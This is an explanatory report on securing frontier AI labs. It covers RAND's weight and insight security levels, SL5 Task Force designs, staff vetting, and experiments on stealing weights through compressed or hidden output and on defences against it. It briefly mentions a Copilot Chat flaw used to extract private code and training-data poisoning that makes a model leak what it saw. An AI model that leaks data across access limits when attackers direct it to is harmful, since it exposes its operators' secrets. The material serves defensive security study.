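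The levels also specify security staffing and layers of defence. An SL3 lab needs a security team of at least 24 people or 5% of its workforce, whichever is larger. An SL4 lab needs about 100 people, at least ten of whom have direct experience of state hackers. RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after all the others had failed.

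### Why SL4 and SL5 need different hardware

At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at any point where a failure would expose the weights, mainly because of zero-days (unpublished flaws). A lab with good monitoring and a few layers of software may withstand an attacker who knows two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 can defeat each layer and the monitoring too. Code can't overcome a physical limit in the same way, because a cable that can carry only a little data stays slow whatever the attacker runs at either end.

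An egress limit caps how much data can leave a secured network in a given time. For SL4, RAND suggests an annual limit of about 5% of the size of the weights, so a thief who used the whole allowance would need about 20 years to copy them. But weights still work fairly well when compressed, and a fraction of them might be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the full file. Under that assumption, a 5% cap based on the full file size would let a thief take a useful copy in two years or less.

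Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted or shielded from the machine's operators while it is being processed. Encrypting stored weights is easy, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them, and an intruder who controls the machine might copy them then. Under RAND's SL4 rules, the key would exist only inside a protected part of the chip, which would run only audited code and release only the model's answers. The experts overwhelmingly backed this, but the confidential computing available for AI chips in 2024 did not protect against someone with physical access to the chips.

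SL4 also requires at least a separate room in the data centre for the lab's machines, so RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't reach that level. Outside connections would pass through simple chips that can't run arbitrary code, and nobody could bring a phone or laptop near the machines.

SL5 gives a lab two ways to store weights. The first is a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month. For a one-terabyte model, SL4 allows the same amount per year, but SL5 requires several people to approve whatever leaves. The second is a sealed device that holds the weights and answers queries but cannot release them. Similar devices, called hardware security modules, already guard the secret keys behind internet encryption. RAND called for versions large and fast enough for AI, which would be more useful than an isolated network to a lab that wants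 to keep selling its model.

RAND thought labs could complete most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. These include centralising copies of the weights, cutting the number of people with access and running insider threat programmes. Labs had not fully carried out any of these in 2024. RAND thought measures against the most capable states might take five years. It called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected a lab would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

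### Designs and standards since 2025

The SL5 Task Force, a group of lab security staff, former officials and data centre companies, has been trying since March 2025 to turn SL5 into something a lab could build. In a talk that May, *Security*, its co-leader Thiergart (2025) said it had around 40 people and wanted to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years. The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims for 2028 or 2029, about when RAND's five years end. It concentrates on things a lab must start years ahead, such as buildings and chips, so that the lab could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The contributors include OpenAI's head of security and a deputy head at Anthropic, though according to the draft, being listed doesn't imply endorsement.

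RAND's hardest problem was protecting a model that customers use online. The Task Force mostly avoids this problem by designing for a lab that is close to automating AI research. Such a lab's best model is worth more used inside the company than sold to customers, so it can run on an air-gapped network.

Within that network, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building and running only code that the lab has tested and signed. Researchers couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, so they would experiment on the wider network, where the model could also test its own research ideas in confined machines. Hardware would limit how much data could leave each enclave, and anything too large for that limit would travel on encrypted physical media. To keep ordinary work below the limit, the lab could run data-heavy jobs inside the enclave or delete the model's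 long working notes before sending out its answer.

This kind of isolation is possible without a remote site. Thiergart and colleagues would let researchers connect from an office in San Francisco, provided it met the same standards as the rest of the network: no windows where safety codes permit, no wireless devices, shielding against stray signals, and two people with the highest internal clearance present at all times. The weak point is the line between the office and the data centre, as Harris and Harris's specialists warned. The Task Force proposes putting two encryption devices from different suppliers on each line, but lists as an open question whether that is enough.

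Hardware security still lags. Thiergart and colleagues find that memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and that the makers of commercial AI chips still don't claim their chips can resist physical attack. A lab can't fix this by itself, so its best hope is to persuade chip companies to strengthen these protections while they are designing the next generation.

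RAND has become more optimistic about at least one kind of facility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a purpose-built SL5 site for running finished models, with strict separation between parts of the system and devices that let data pass in only one direction. The researchers say it "can be built today with proven technologies" and recommend it for national security and emergency response. In their March 2026 slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer (of RAND) and Young conclude that adding controls to general-purpose systems has "limited upside". They prefer to treat the data centre as a factory, with fixed software and hardly any people on site.

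Official standards are at an earlier stage. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report with input from 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* explains that existing standards fall short partly because ordinary monitoring may not be able to keep up with the volume of data, and because few standards outside classified work deal properly with stray signals. The report recommends adding AI-specific rules to a proven baseline, as the Task Force has done with a catalogue of controls from NIST, the US standards agency.

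The US government's AI Action Plan calls for new standards for high-security AI data centres, according to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026). NIST's July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes a typical AI data centre and, according to the legal briefing *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, compares its risks with those of a conventional supercomputing centre. Guidelines are still to come. NIST's agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) included talks on the Task Force's SL5 rules and a RAND standard for SL3. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* also extends the method to research insights, with a separate set of five levels.

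### How far to trust the scores

The feasibility scores are expert opinions and are less exact than they look. RAND calls each one a "center of mass" rather than a true average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, so some scores may reflect very few people's views. The experts also disagreed most about OC4 and OC5, where a mistake would have the greatest consequences.

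Some scores look doubtful even by RAND's own account. RAND writes that minor criminals can find out where an employee lives and threaten to stab them, yet extortion gets the minimum score for OC1 and OC2. The scores take willingness into account, so perhaps the experts thought such criminals were unlikely to go that far to steal an AI model.

The cut-off is a bigger problem because RAND treats a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", even though a 1 can mean a 15% chance of success. Five independent attempts at 15% each have a 56% chance of at least one success. A lab that many criminal groups want to rob could therefore face attacks that its security level was not designed to stop.

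The best argument for RAND's approach is that little better evidence is available. National security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a table built only from public cases would make states look weaker than they are. Where hard evidence did exist, the researchers threw out opinions that contradicted it. This approach is reasonable for ranking defences, but it can't make the percentages reliable.

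The scores are also dated, because RAND meant them to describe 2024 and defined attackers by what people and money could do then. AISI's simulated intrusions cost about $85 an attempt, so an OC1 amateur's $1,000 would now pay for 11 attempts by an AI model. Not all would succeed, and a real break-in is harder to arrange than a simulation, but an amateur no longer has to rely on their own skill. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen less-resourced attackers in particular. RAND did mark seven attacks as likely to change very quickly, including social engineering (tricking staff), but finding zero-days was not among them.

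### Whether written levels reward paperwork

A known problem with lists of security measures is that a company can complete the list, pass its audit and still be easy to steal from. RAND warned that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's own weak points, and said that its levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Two years later, the Task Force has written a standard for SL5 and RAND is presenting one for SL3.

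Many classified government networks are air-gapped and run automatic tests to check that nothing inside can reach the internet. Even so, one expert told RAND that unintended connections happened on such networks about 300 times a year. Their operators take isolation extremely seriously, so a lab with less experience would probably do no better.

But the operators knew about those connections because they were testing for them, and RAND's levels include similar tests. At SL3, a well-funded outside team gets employee credentials and the source code and tries to break in. At SL4, software inside the secure area keeps trying to send data out. If one independent layer fails, the whole system fails. A lab that ran these tests honestly would soon learn whether its protections worked, so a claim to have reached a level is much more credible when the lab includes the results.

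Without written levels, each lab would decide for itself what counts as secure, and outsiders would have no way to compare one lab's promises with another's. A later RAND report outlines several options for who should check whether labs meet the levels, including government enforcement for the riskiest developers and an industry body that certifies its members. An industry body would have an incentive to be lenient with the companies that fund it.

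### Whether anyone can keep out a determined state

RAND's experts disagreed most about what it would take to defend against the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Both groups presumably included people with relevant experience, and much of the evidence that might resolve the disagreement is secret.

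The table partly supports the pessimists, since it gives an OC5 attacker a 60–80% chance of getting into an air-gapped network and a 40–60% chance of breaking tamper-resistant hardware. But to steal the weights from a full SL5 system, an attacker would have to get past eight independent layers and then get a very large file out. If each layer failed 70% of the time, all eight would fail only about 6% of the time. The true risk would be higher, because one well-placed insider might weaken several layers at once, but the pessimists would still need to explain why eight layers would add almost no protection.

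Whether SL5 is possible also depends on how the model is used. In 2024 RAND said it wasn't feasible to use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its 2026 design is consistent with that, because it describes a specially built facility that runs finished models and does not train new ones. The design weakens the argument that SL5 is out of reach for every purpose, but it doesn't help much with a public chatbot. Its security is also only a prediction until somebody builds the facility and skilled attackers try to break in.

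Staff may be harder to secure than machines. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting may not be good enough for SL5, and suggest that labs may need classified contracts or new laws to get the government's help. Some of the best equipment is also restricted. For example, only the government and its contractors can get the strongest encryption devices that the NSA certifies. A lab that wants to fully meet SL5 may therefore have to accept a much closer relationship with the government, which some of its researchers and customers would dislike.

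Even if SL5 is possible, it could slow research so much that no lab would choose it. Lower levels would also slow some work. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, which SL3 already forbids outside an isolated network. At SL4, common machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it depends on so much other code. RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they would disrupt little work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. The experts also disagreed about whether a lab could get the number of people with access down to the low tens.

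The usual reply is that good design can remove much of the burden because, as Nevo points out, few staff need to read the weights. Comer and Young report that security and usability demands can be balanced once designers look at what users need. Thiergart and colleagues confine the strictest rules to the enclaves for the same reason. This reply seems right for much everyday research, but less so for training, which has to happen where the weights are. Training one model across several sites would be difficult under a rule that keeps each enclave in one building and its egress limit low. The Task Force concedes that such training may be infeasible. Its one suggestion, which it calls speculative, is for the sites to train separately and exchange updates once a day on encrypted physical media.

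## Keeping research ideas secret

An egress limit protects model weights because the file is so large, but it does almost nothing to protect an idea. For a one-terabyte model, RAND's SL4 would allow about 50 gigabytes a year to leave the secured network, or roughly 1,600 bytes a second. At that rate, a page explaining a new training method would get out in about two seconds. A thief may not even need the network if a researcher describes the method in conversation.

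Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that early OpenAI staff used to say they could write their secret on a grain of rice. Enough of what a lab knows can be stated that briefly to make ideas much harder to guard than weights.

### Why ideas leak more easily than weights

RAND addressed this problem in a July 2026 report on "algorithmic insights", its term for research insights. The term excludes model weights and raw datasets. Some insights are tricks that take a few sentences to explain, while others are training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code.

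RAND finds no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to defend. Its example is the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, which is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Knowing what doesn't work is also valuable, because it lets a rival skip experiments that have already failed.

An idea also exists in several forms. A training method may be in the code, in an internal document and in the memory of the people who developed it, so a thief can copy the code, steal the document or get a developer to talk. Labs can keep weights off laptops, as RAND's weight study recommends, but they can't keep a method out of their researchers' memories.

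Some ideas become visible once a product is on sale. RAND gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Once rivals could use such a model, they could see that the approach worked, and only the details of how to train one stayed secret.

A stolen method can greatly benefit a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to use it. RAND cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a rival whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much computing power to reach the same performance.

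RAND also points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests after reportedly using a tenth of the computing power or less. This comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because its published cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

### RAND's five levels for ideas

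RAND built the new framework much as it had built the one for weights. Twenty specialists took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in San Francisco and ten by worksheet, and the researchers interviewed eight experts at greater length. Participants judged, yes or no, whether each class of attacker could carry out each attack and whether defences would help. The researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5 and looked for gaps between what attackers could do and what each level would stop.

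Scores made this way may be a better measure of how many experts thought an attack feasible than of how often it would succeed. The group was also weighted toward security experts, with only one participant specialising in AI research and one in AI safety, so it may have been less able to judge how much a rule would slow researchers down.

RAND's report divides insights into three classes. Training insights include model designs, ways of cleaning data and rules for how large to make a model. Post-training insights improve a finished model cheaply, for instance by training it on people's preferences between answers. Inference insights make a model run faster or get better answers from it. RAND suggests that post-training and inference insights may need particular attention when the concern is misuse, because a small team could apply them to a model anyone can download.

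The researchers list 44 ways to steal an idea, 38 of them from the weight study. The six new ones are getting information from former employees, drawing people out in conversation, watching a building from outside, bugging it from inside, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it has seen. Several of these would be nearly useless for stealing weights. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which went unnoticed until 1952. A device like that could pick up researchers explaining their results, but it couldn't extract a terabyte of weights.

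Participants rated several routes as feasible even for OC1 amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

RAND sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. They work like the levels for weights, and at each one RAND assumes the weights are also suitably protected.

| Level | Main measures it adds | How the lab divides knowledge |
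|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private copies of AI models for internal testing, intrusion detection | No division |
| ISL2 | Encrypted devices and messages, security training, exit procedures, whistleblower protection | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it, by custom |
| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels on documents, no personal devices or removable drives, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Compartments with codewords, their own nondisclosure agreements and logged transfers |
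| ISL4 | Air-gapped systems, soundproof and shielded rooms, travel rules, review of publications, searches on leaving | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two people needed for the most sensitive insights |
| ISL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Separate staff, facilities and suppliers for the most sensitive compartments |

One ISL2 measure has the lab control whether models train on its own research insights. This also makes stolen weights less useful, and it addresses Banerjee's worry that a model trained on internal documents could reveal the methods used to build it.

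A lab can choose different security levels for its weights and its ideas, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for ideas. RAND supposes, without having inspected them, that many developers may already have the measures in ISL1 and ISL2. ISL3 resembles what defence contractors already do. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a lab works, and ISL5 would resemble Los Alamos, with travel restrictions and researchers who may have to live beside their workplace. These restrictions would affect more of daily work than the strictest protection for weights, which Nevo expects to isolate only small groups.

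The specialists agreed on the lower levels and on the need to divide knowledge, but disagreed on expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted these were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. Each group may be generalising from the attacks it has faced.

### Sensitivity levels for assets and staff

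RAND lets each lab decide which ideas deserve protection. The SL5 Task Force has a scheme called sensitivity levels (SenL) for turning such decisions into everyday rules. On the forum Hacker News, luiscosio, who helped develop it, described it as a practical clearance system for a lab's assets. The lab labels its weights, training data, test sets, software tools for AI agents and other assets by how dangerous they would be in the wrong hands. Each label determines who can access the asset, where it can run, what the lab logs and whether two people must be involved.

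The Task Force's draft standard applies the levels to people. Thiergart and colleagues propose that a lab give every job a level, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for people trusted with the model weights. The two descriptions are consistent if a person's level depends on the most sensitive thing they can access.

Everyone would fill in a long background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. Staff at the top two levels, and people who know them, would also have to sit for interviews. The obligations grow with the level:

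- SenL-1 and SenL-2 staff sign a standard nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge that the lab monitors them.
- SenL-3 staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- SenL-4 staff must report their travel and accept two-party authorisation.
- SenL-5 staff follow special rules for handling the weights and accept restrictions after they leave the company.

The lab would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, a surprisingly small difference.

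The scheme is better suited to protecting weights than ideas. Thiergart and colleagues list research that could help an adversary catch up as one of the assets SL5 should protect, but they base a job's level on access to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. A researcher who invents an important training method but can never read the weights could therefore end up at a modest level, unless the separate, more detailed framework covers such cases.

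The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later version of its vetting rules, describes two paths under development, SenL and a formal partnership with the government. The Task Force thinks the partnership would give the strongest assurance, but labs could start using SenL without waiting for officials or new laws. Thiergart and colleagues still list as open questions how to screen people who aren't US citizens and how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois allow.

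### One method, from notebook to training run

Suppose a researcher at an ISL3 lab discovers a new rule for adjusting a model's weights during training, and early results suggest that it halves the computing power needed. A real lab would divide the work in its own way, but the need to know might spread roughly like this:

| Stage | Who needs the whole method | Who needs only part of it |
|---|---|---|
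| Notebook | The researcher and one collaborator | Their manager: how large the gain might be |
| Small test runs | The same two people | Staff who run the cluster: how many chips, and for how long |
| Internal review | Three colleagues who try to show that the gain isn't real | Research leaders: the reviewers' verdict |
| Choice of data | Nobody new | The data team: how the gain varies with the mix of training data |
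| Full training run | Ten engineers who build the method into the training code | Operators: which readings are normal and when to stop the run; executives: the cost and expected result |

RAND uses an imaginary lab to show what happens to the data team's request at each level. With no security rules, a member of the training team pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the data specialist downloads it to her laptop. At ISL2, she has to go through her manager, and the training team's leader sends her a summary. At ISL3, someone inside the training compartment writes a version that leaves out the techniques, and the monitoring system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged material before.

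At ISL4, two people approve the transfer of information to a researcher, and the lab marks her copy so that it can trace a leak back to her. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works in the compartment that holds the information. Administrators pass on her question, two researchers write the answer, a security officer checks it, and someone hands it over on a removable drive.

In the table, 15 people know the whole method by the time of the full run. Using Nevo's figure of 98% confidence in each person, the chance that all 15 stay loyal is 0.98^15, or about 74%. If 50 people had read the method in a chat channel, the chance would be about 36%. Aschenbrenner guesses that a few dozen people know each breakthrough. If that means 36 people, the chance is about 48%.

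Two-party authorisation protects research ideas much less than it protects weights. It can stop one person from copying a file, but not from explaining an idea they already know. Compartments have a similar limit, since one person recruited from the training team would be enough to give away a training method. The lab's other secrets would be safer because, as RAND points out, an ISL5 thief would have to attack each compartment separately to learn everything.

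A method is hardest to keep secret at the last stage, when it has to become part of code that many people maintain. One of RAND's ISL3 measures is to combine the protected pieces only when a job needs them. An AI coding assistant with access to the entire codebase can undo this by suggesting one team's method to another. In 2025, researchers also found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract code from private repositories. ISL4 bans assistants that send code to outside companies, but an internal assistant also needs limits on its access, preferably the same ones as the person using it.

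That will be difficult in the kind of lab the Task Force has in mind, where AI systems do much of the research. An AI system that can draw on every team's results is more useful than one confined to a single compartment, but an attacker who compromised it could steal all of those results.

### Limits on publication

A lab can also stop publishing its ideas. AI researchers have traditionally published their work. For example, Google researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper that the company's competitors were free to build on.

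Google DeepMind had become more guarded about publishing its research by 2025, according to a Financial Times report that drew on seven current and former research scientists. The report described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes the report, adds that "strategic" papers about generative AI faced a six-month embargo and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that some papers were never published.

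These articles all rely on the same newspaper report, so they count as one piece of evidence. The report is fairly good evidence that the rules changed, since seven people with direct experience spoke to the reporters. It doesn't show how many papers the rules delayed, or whether they slowed any competitor.

In these accounts, the company's motive was commercial advantage and had little to do with theft. It still adopted a form of publication review, which RAND doesn't ask for until ISL4. Labs probably find it easier to adopt measures that help them against competitors than measures that only help against spies.

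A six-month embargo is about twice as long as the three-month lead that Raschka measured for the best closed models over the leading open-weight one in December 2026. It could therefore keep an idea private until the idea no longer gives much advantage, provided nobody else discovers it first. RAND notes that some innovations are valuable for only a few weeks, while others may stay valuable for years.

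The same rules can also hide unwelcome results. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Such papers may not contain any method worth stealing. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but when papers are withheld they miss findings from people with far better access.

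### What secrecy costs a lab

In RAND's example, a question that once took a single chat message would, at ISL5, take the time of at least four other people. This kind of delay matters most in the early stages of research, when people don't yet know what to ask. The data specialist can request a summary only if she already suspects that the training method affects her work, and nobody will tell her if she doesn't.

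Dividing research into compartments probably also leads to duplicated work. Researchers in two compartments may try the same bad idea because neither group can see the other's failures, and a failed experiment at a frontier lab can use a great many chips. A list of failures open to all researchers would prevent this, but it would also be a valuable target for theft.

Compartments also weaken internal criticism. The three reviewers in the worked example might miss a mistake that someone outside the compartment would have noticed immediately. Safety problems are easier to miss too, because fewer people can see that a method makes a model behave badly. That may be the best reason to keep the whistleblower protections that RAND includes at ISL2, although staff also need someone outside their compartment who is allowed to hear their concerns.

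It is uncertain how much these measures hinder research. RAND reports its participants' judgement but no measurements of how much slower a divided lab works, and the articles about DeepMind don't measure the effect either. The head of an AI start-up warned in The Next Web that DeepMind's limits will stifle innovation, but has an interest in reading Google's research. RAND's participants mostly agreed that strict measures would be effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether a particular lab's ideas were worth the expense.

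Whether secrecy is worth the slowdown depends partly on how rivals make progress. Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown would set a lab back about five weeks a year. Keeping ideas secret for an extra six months is easily worth that if a rival would otherwise copy everything at once, but the lab gains little if the rival mostly makes its own discoveries. Few labs can know which kind of rival they have. ISL1 and ISL2 are little enough of a burden to be worthwhile in either case, and ISL3 probably is too for the few methods that give a lab its lead. The case for ISL4 and ISL5 depends on believing that a capable state is trying to steal those methods.

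None of the levels fully stops ideas from leaving with people who change jobs. A lab can remind departing staff of their agreements, and it can sue or ask prosecutors to act if they take documents, but it can't make them forget what they know. RAND observes that many may not realise which parts of their knowledge are proprietary. Compartments reduce how much each person can take with them. Labs also benefit when they hire from rivals, so they have mixed feelings about stopping people from moving.

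## Experiments on technical barriers to copying weights

Weights, unlike ideas, have to leave a lab as a file, so engineers can try to slow the transfer or lock the file inside hardware. Most published tests of these barriers used open-weight models small enough to run on a few chips. How well the results apply to a frontier data centre depends on the barrier.

### How long a copy takes

An egress limit, which Anthropic says it already uses, makes a large model slow to steal. The time needed to copy a model is its file size divided by the rate at which data can leave undetected. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it at 10 gigabytes a day takes 200 days. If the thief first compresses the file sixteenfold, to 125 gigabytes, copying it takes 12.5 days.

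The delay helps only if the lab catches the thief in the meantime. If the security team has a 1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, a 200-day theft succeeds about 13% of the time and a 12.5-day theft about 88% of the time. RAND's SL4 cap of 5% of the file per year is far stricter than 10 gigabytes a day. Under that cap, even the compressed copy would take 15 months to steal, and by then an equally capable model would probably be free to download.

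A lab can work under so low a cap only if little data has to leave for legitimate reasons. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) argues that a lab's best model may write roughly as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters, or at most a few orders of magnitude more, because a lab that expected much heavier use would do better to spend more on training. If that is right, stealing the weights would take up a conspicuous share of all outgoing traffic. Greenblatt proposes keeping the model in an inner data centre, compressing its answers before they leave, and expanding them in an outer data centre that holds only a weaker model.

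Greenblatt, who says he isn't a security expert, guessed that this had a 25% chance of cheaply stopping every theft short of someone physically carrying the weights out, and a 60% chance of being at least a useful line of defence.

### Compressing the weights

The sixteenfold figure comes from Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They assume an attacker who has broken into the server and can read unencrypted weights, but can't enter the building. The attacker has to hide the stolen data inside ordinary answers sent to accounts the attacker controls. Most compression methods have to produce a model that still runs efficiently, but a thief can accept much rougher compression and repair the damage later with some extra training.

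The main test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers compressed it about fourteenfold, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, and then trained it on a billion tokens, equal to about 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. Compressed to the same size with AQLM, a leading conventional method, the model scored 23.5%, no better than guessing. Random weights given the same training also scored at chance, so the model's ability had survived compression.

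A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter. The smaller model scored 55.5% at 2 bits per parameter in a file less than a third the size, so it would have been more useful to a thief. However, the larger model received only a twentieth as much repair training, and the study can't separate the effects of reduced training and compression.

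Brown and colleagues also suggest that big models may be compressible by 100-fold or more. They base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals. Llama-3-70B's weights still matched well at a tenth of a bit per parameter, but the researchers didn't run full evaluations to see whether the compressed model still worked. A frontier lab should probably plan for sixteenfold compression, rather than the tenfold RAND advised assuming, and treat 100-fold as a possibility.

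The study also estimates how long it would take to steal a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, its rough stand-in for GPT-4. The attacker has up to 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to them. Compression is 32-fold, and the lab has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day. Those figures give the following results:

| What each user receives in a day | Time to copy the full file | Time to copy the compressed file | Chance of finishing unnoticed, full file | Chance of finishing unnoticed, compressed |
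|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% | 83% |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% | 99.6% |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours | 99% | Almost 100% |

Compression makes the most difference when the service is text-only. If the service includes images, the thief usually succeeds even without compressing the file, because the assumed chance of detection is so low. If the lab had a 5% chance of noticing each day, it would stop nearly every 118-day theft but only about one in six of the 3.7-day thefts. The estimate also favors the thief by assuming 32-fold compression, since the small model lost eight points on MMLU at about 28-fold.

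One lesson for defenders is to keep the language model on servers that send out only text, and to produce images and speech elsewhere. The servers that hold the language model's weights can then have a much lower cap on outgoing data.

Brown and colleagues tested defences that change the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress, which would add about a day to the 12.5-day theft. They also tried repeatedly transforming the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces copied at different times wouldn't fit together. An attacker can partly undo this by converting the pieces to a standard form. The researchers recovered a working layer easily, but recovering a whole model was much harder.

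The researchers prefer the third defence, a forensic watermark, which is a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. It can't stop a theft, but it can help a lab find the server that leaked the weights and prove that a model on sale elsewhere is its own. It is less useful against a state that never lets anyone else see its copy. Adding a watermark took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. However, the repair training in the compression test used about 800 times as many tokens, and the researchers didn't test the watermark against deliberate attempts to remove it.

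### Shrinking and checking the answers

Popular chatbots make a low cap difficult. The study's estimate assumes 100 million daily users, and ten pages of text for each comes to about 3 terabytes a day, more than the file in the worked example. A lab with that much traffic has to shrink the legitimate traffic or get better at spotting stolen data within it.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested ways to shrink model output in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic. Asking a model to rewrite its answer concisely, and then compressing the result, reduced the answer to roughly 3% of its original size. At that rate, 3 terabytes of output would shrink to about 100 gigabytes. Some customers might object to receiving the shorter answer.

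Their more radical method sends only ten bits out of the secure network for each answer. A small model outside the network drafts an answer, asks the large model inside ten yes-or-no questions, and revises its draft. On problems that the small model had failed and a larger one could solve, this corrected between 7% and 72% of the answers, depending on the test. But the small model often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. On one set of school maths problems it corrected 19% of the answers that way, against 23% with the large model's help, and on a harder maths competition it did better alone. Much of the gain therefore came from the small model reconsidering its draft, and ten bits are a poor substitute for the large model's full answer.

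A lab can also check a model's replies for hidden weights. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who fully controls the server running the model and hides pieces of the weights in its replies. The lab records every question and reply, and a separate server reruns a random sample. Models generate text partly at random, but the lab can record the seed, the starting number that determines the random choices. Rerunning a question with the same seed then reproduces an honest reply almost exactly. Small rounding differences leave more than one possible token at only about 2% of positions, so the attacker has little room to hide data.

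On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited the attacker to less than 0.5% of the information they could otherwise have sent, while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of honest tokens. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of roughly one. This is stronger evidence than a test against a known trick, because the researchers calculated the most that any attacker could hide in replies the checker would accept. However, they measured this limit on ordinary prompts, and they acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts that allow more information to be hidden.

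The calculation assumes that weights can't be compressed. With the sixteenfold compression from the other study, the 200 days would fall back to 12.5. The method should still work on frontier models, since it depends on whether a lab can reproduce its own output, not on the model's size. It also requires that the attacker not control the checking server or the logs, which is harder to ensure because anyone able to take over the main servers might reach those too. The checking server can at least be slower and more isolated, and a lab has a commercial reason to run one because it also catches ordinary bugs.

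### Disguising the weights in memory

A thief who can't get into the lab's server might still read the memory of its AI chips from outside. *CloakLM* assumes that the server's operating system and drivers are safe, but that an attacker in the same data centre can copy raw memory or tap the connection to a chip, perhaps through another customer's machine or a device attached to the hardware. The attacker gets raw bytes without being told what they represent, but can often recover the model anyway because standard software stores it in long, unbroken stretches of memory.

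The defence removes that regularity. It loads the model's layers in a random order, scatters their contents across memory and can move them again while the model is in use. It also fills spare capacity on the connection with meaningless traffic. The lab's software records where everything is stored, so the model still gives the same answers.

The developers tested it on Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using one or two Nvidia L40S chips. Where they measured the layout, the share of the model in unbroken stretches fell from over 90% to under 3%. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of an undefended model from a memory copy, but not even 64 megabytes of a defended one. The meaningless traffic had a smaller effect, increasing the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes.

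The experiment only simulated the attack on the connection, and its target was a simple two-way classifier, not a language model. Shuffling cut the rebuilt classifier's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, the same as random guessing.

The defence did not measurably slow the running model as long as shuffles were at least 1,500 steps apart. Each shuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds. The extra traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, or about 37 minutes for a two-terabyte model loaded over one connection. The real delay should be shorter because a lab would load such a model onto many chips in parallel. The model may then stay in memory for weeks before it needs loading again.

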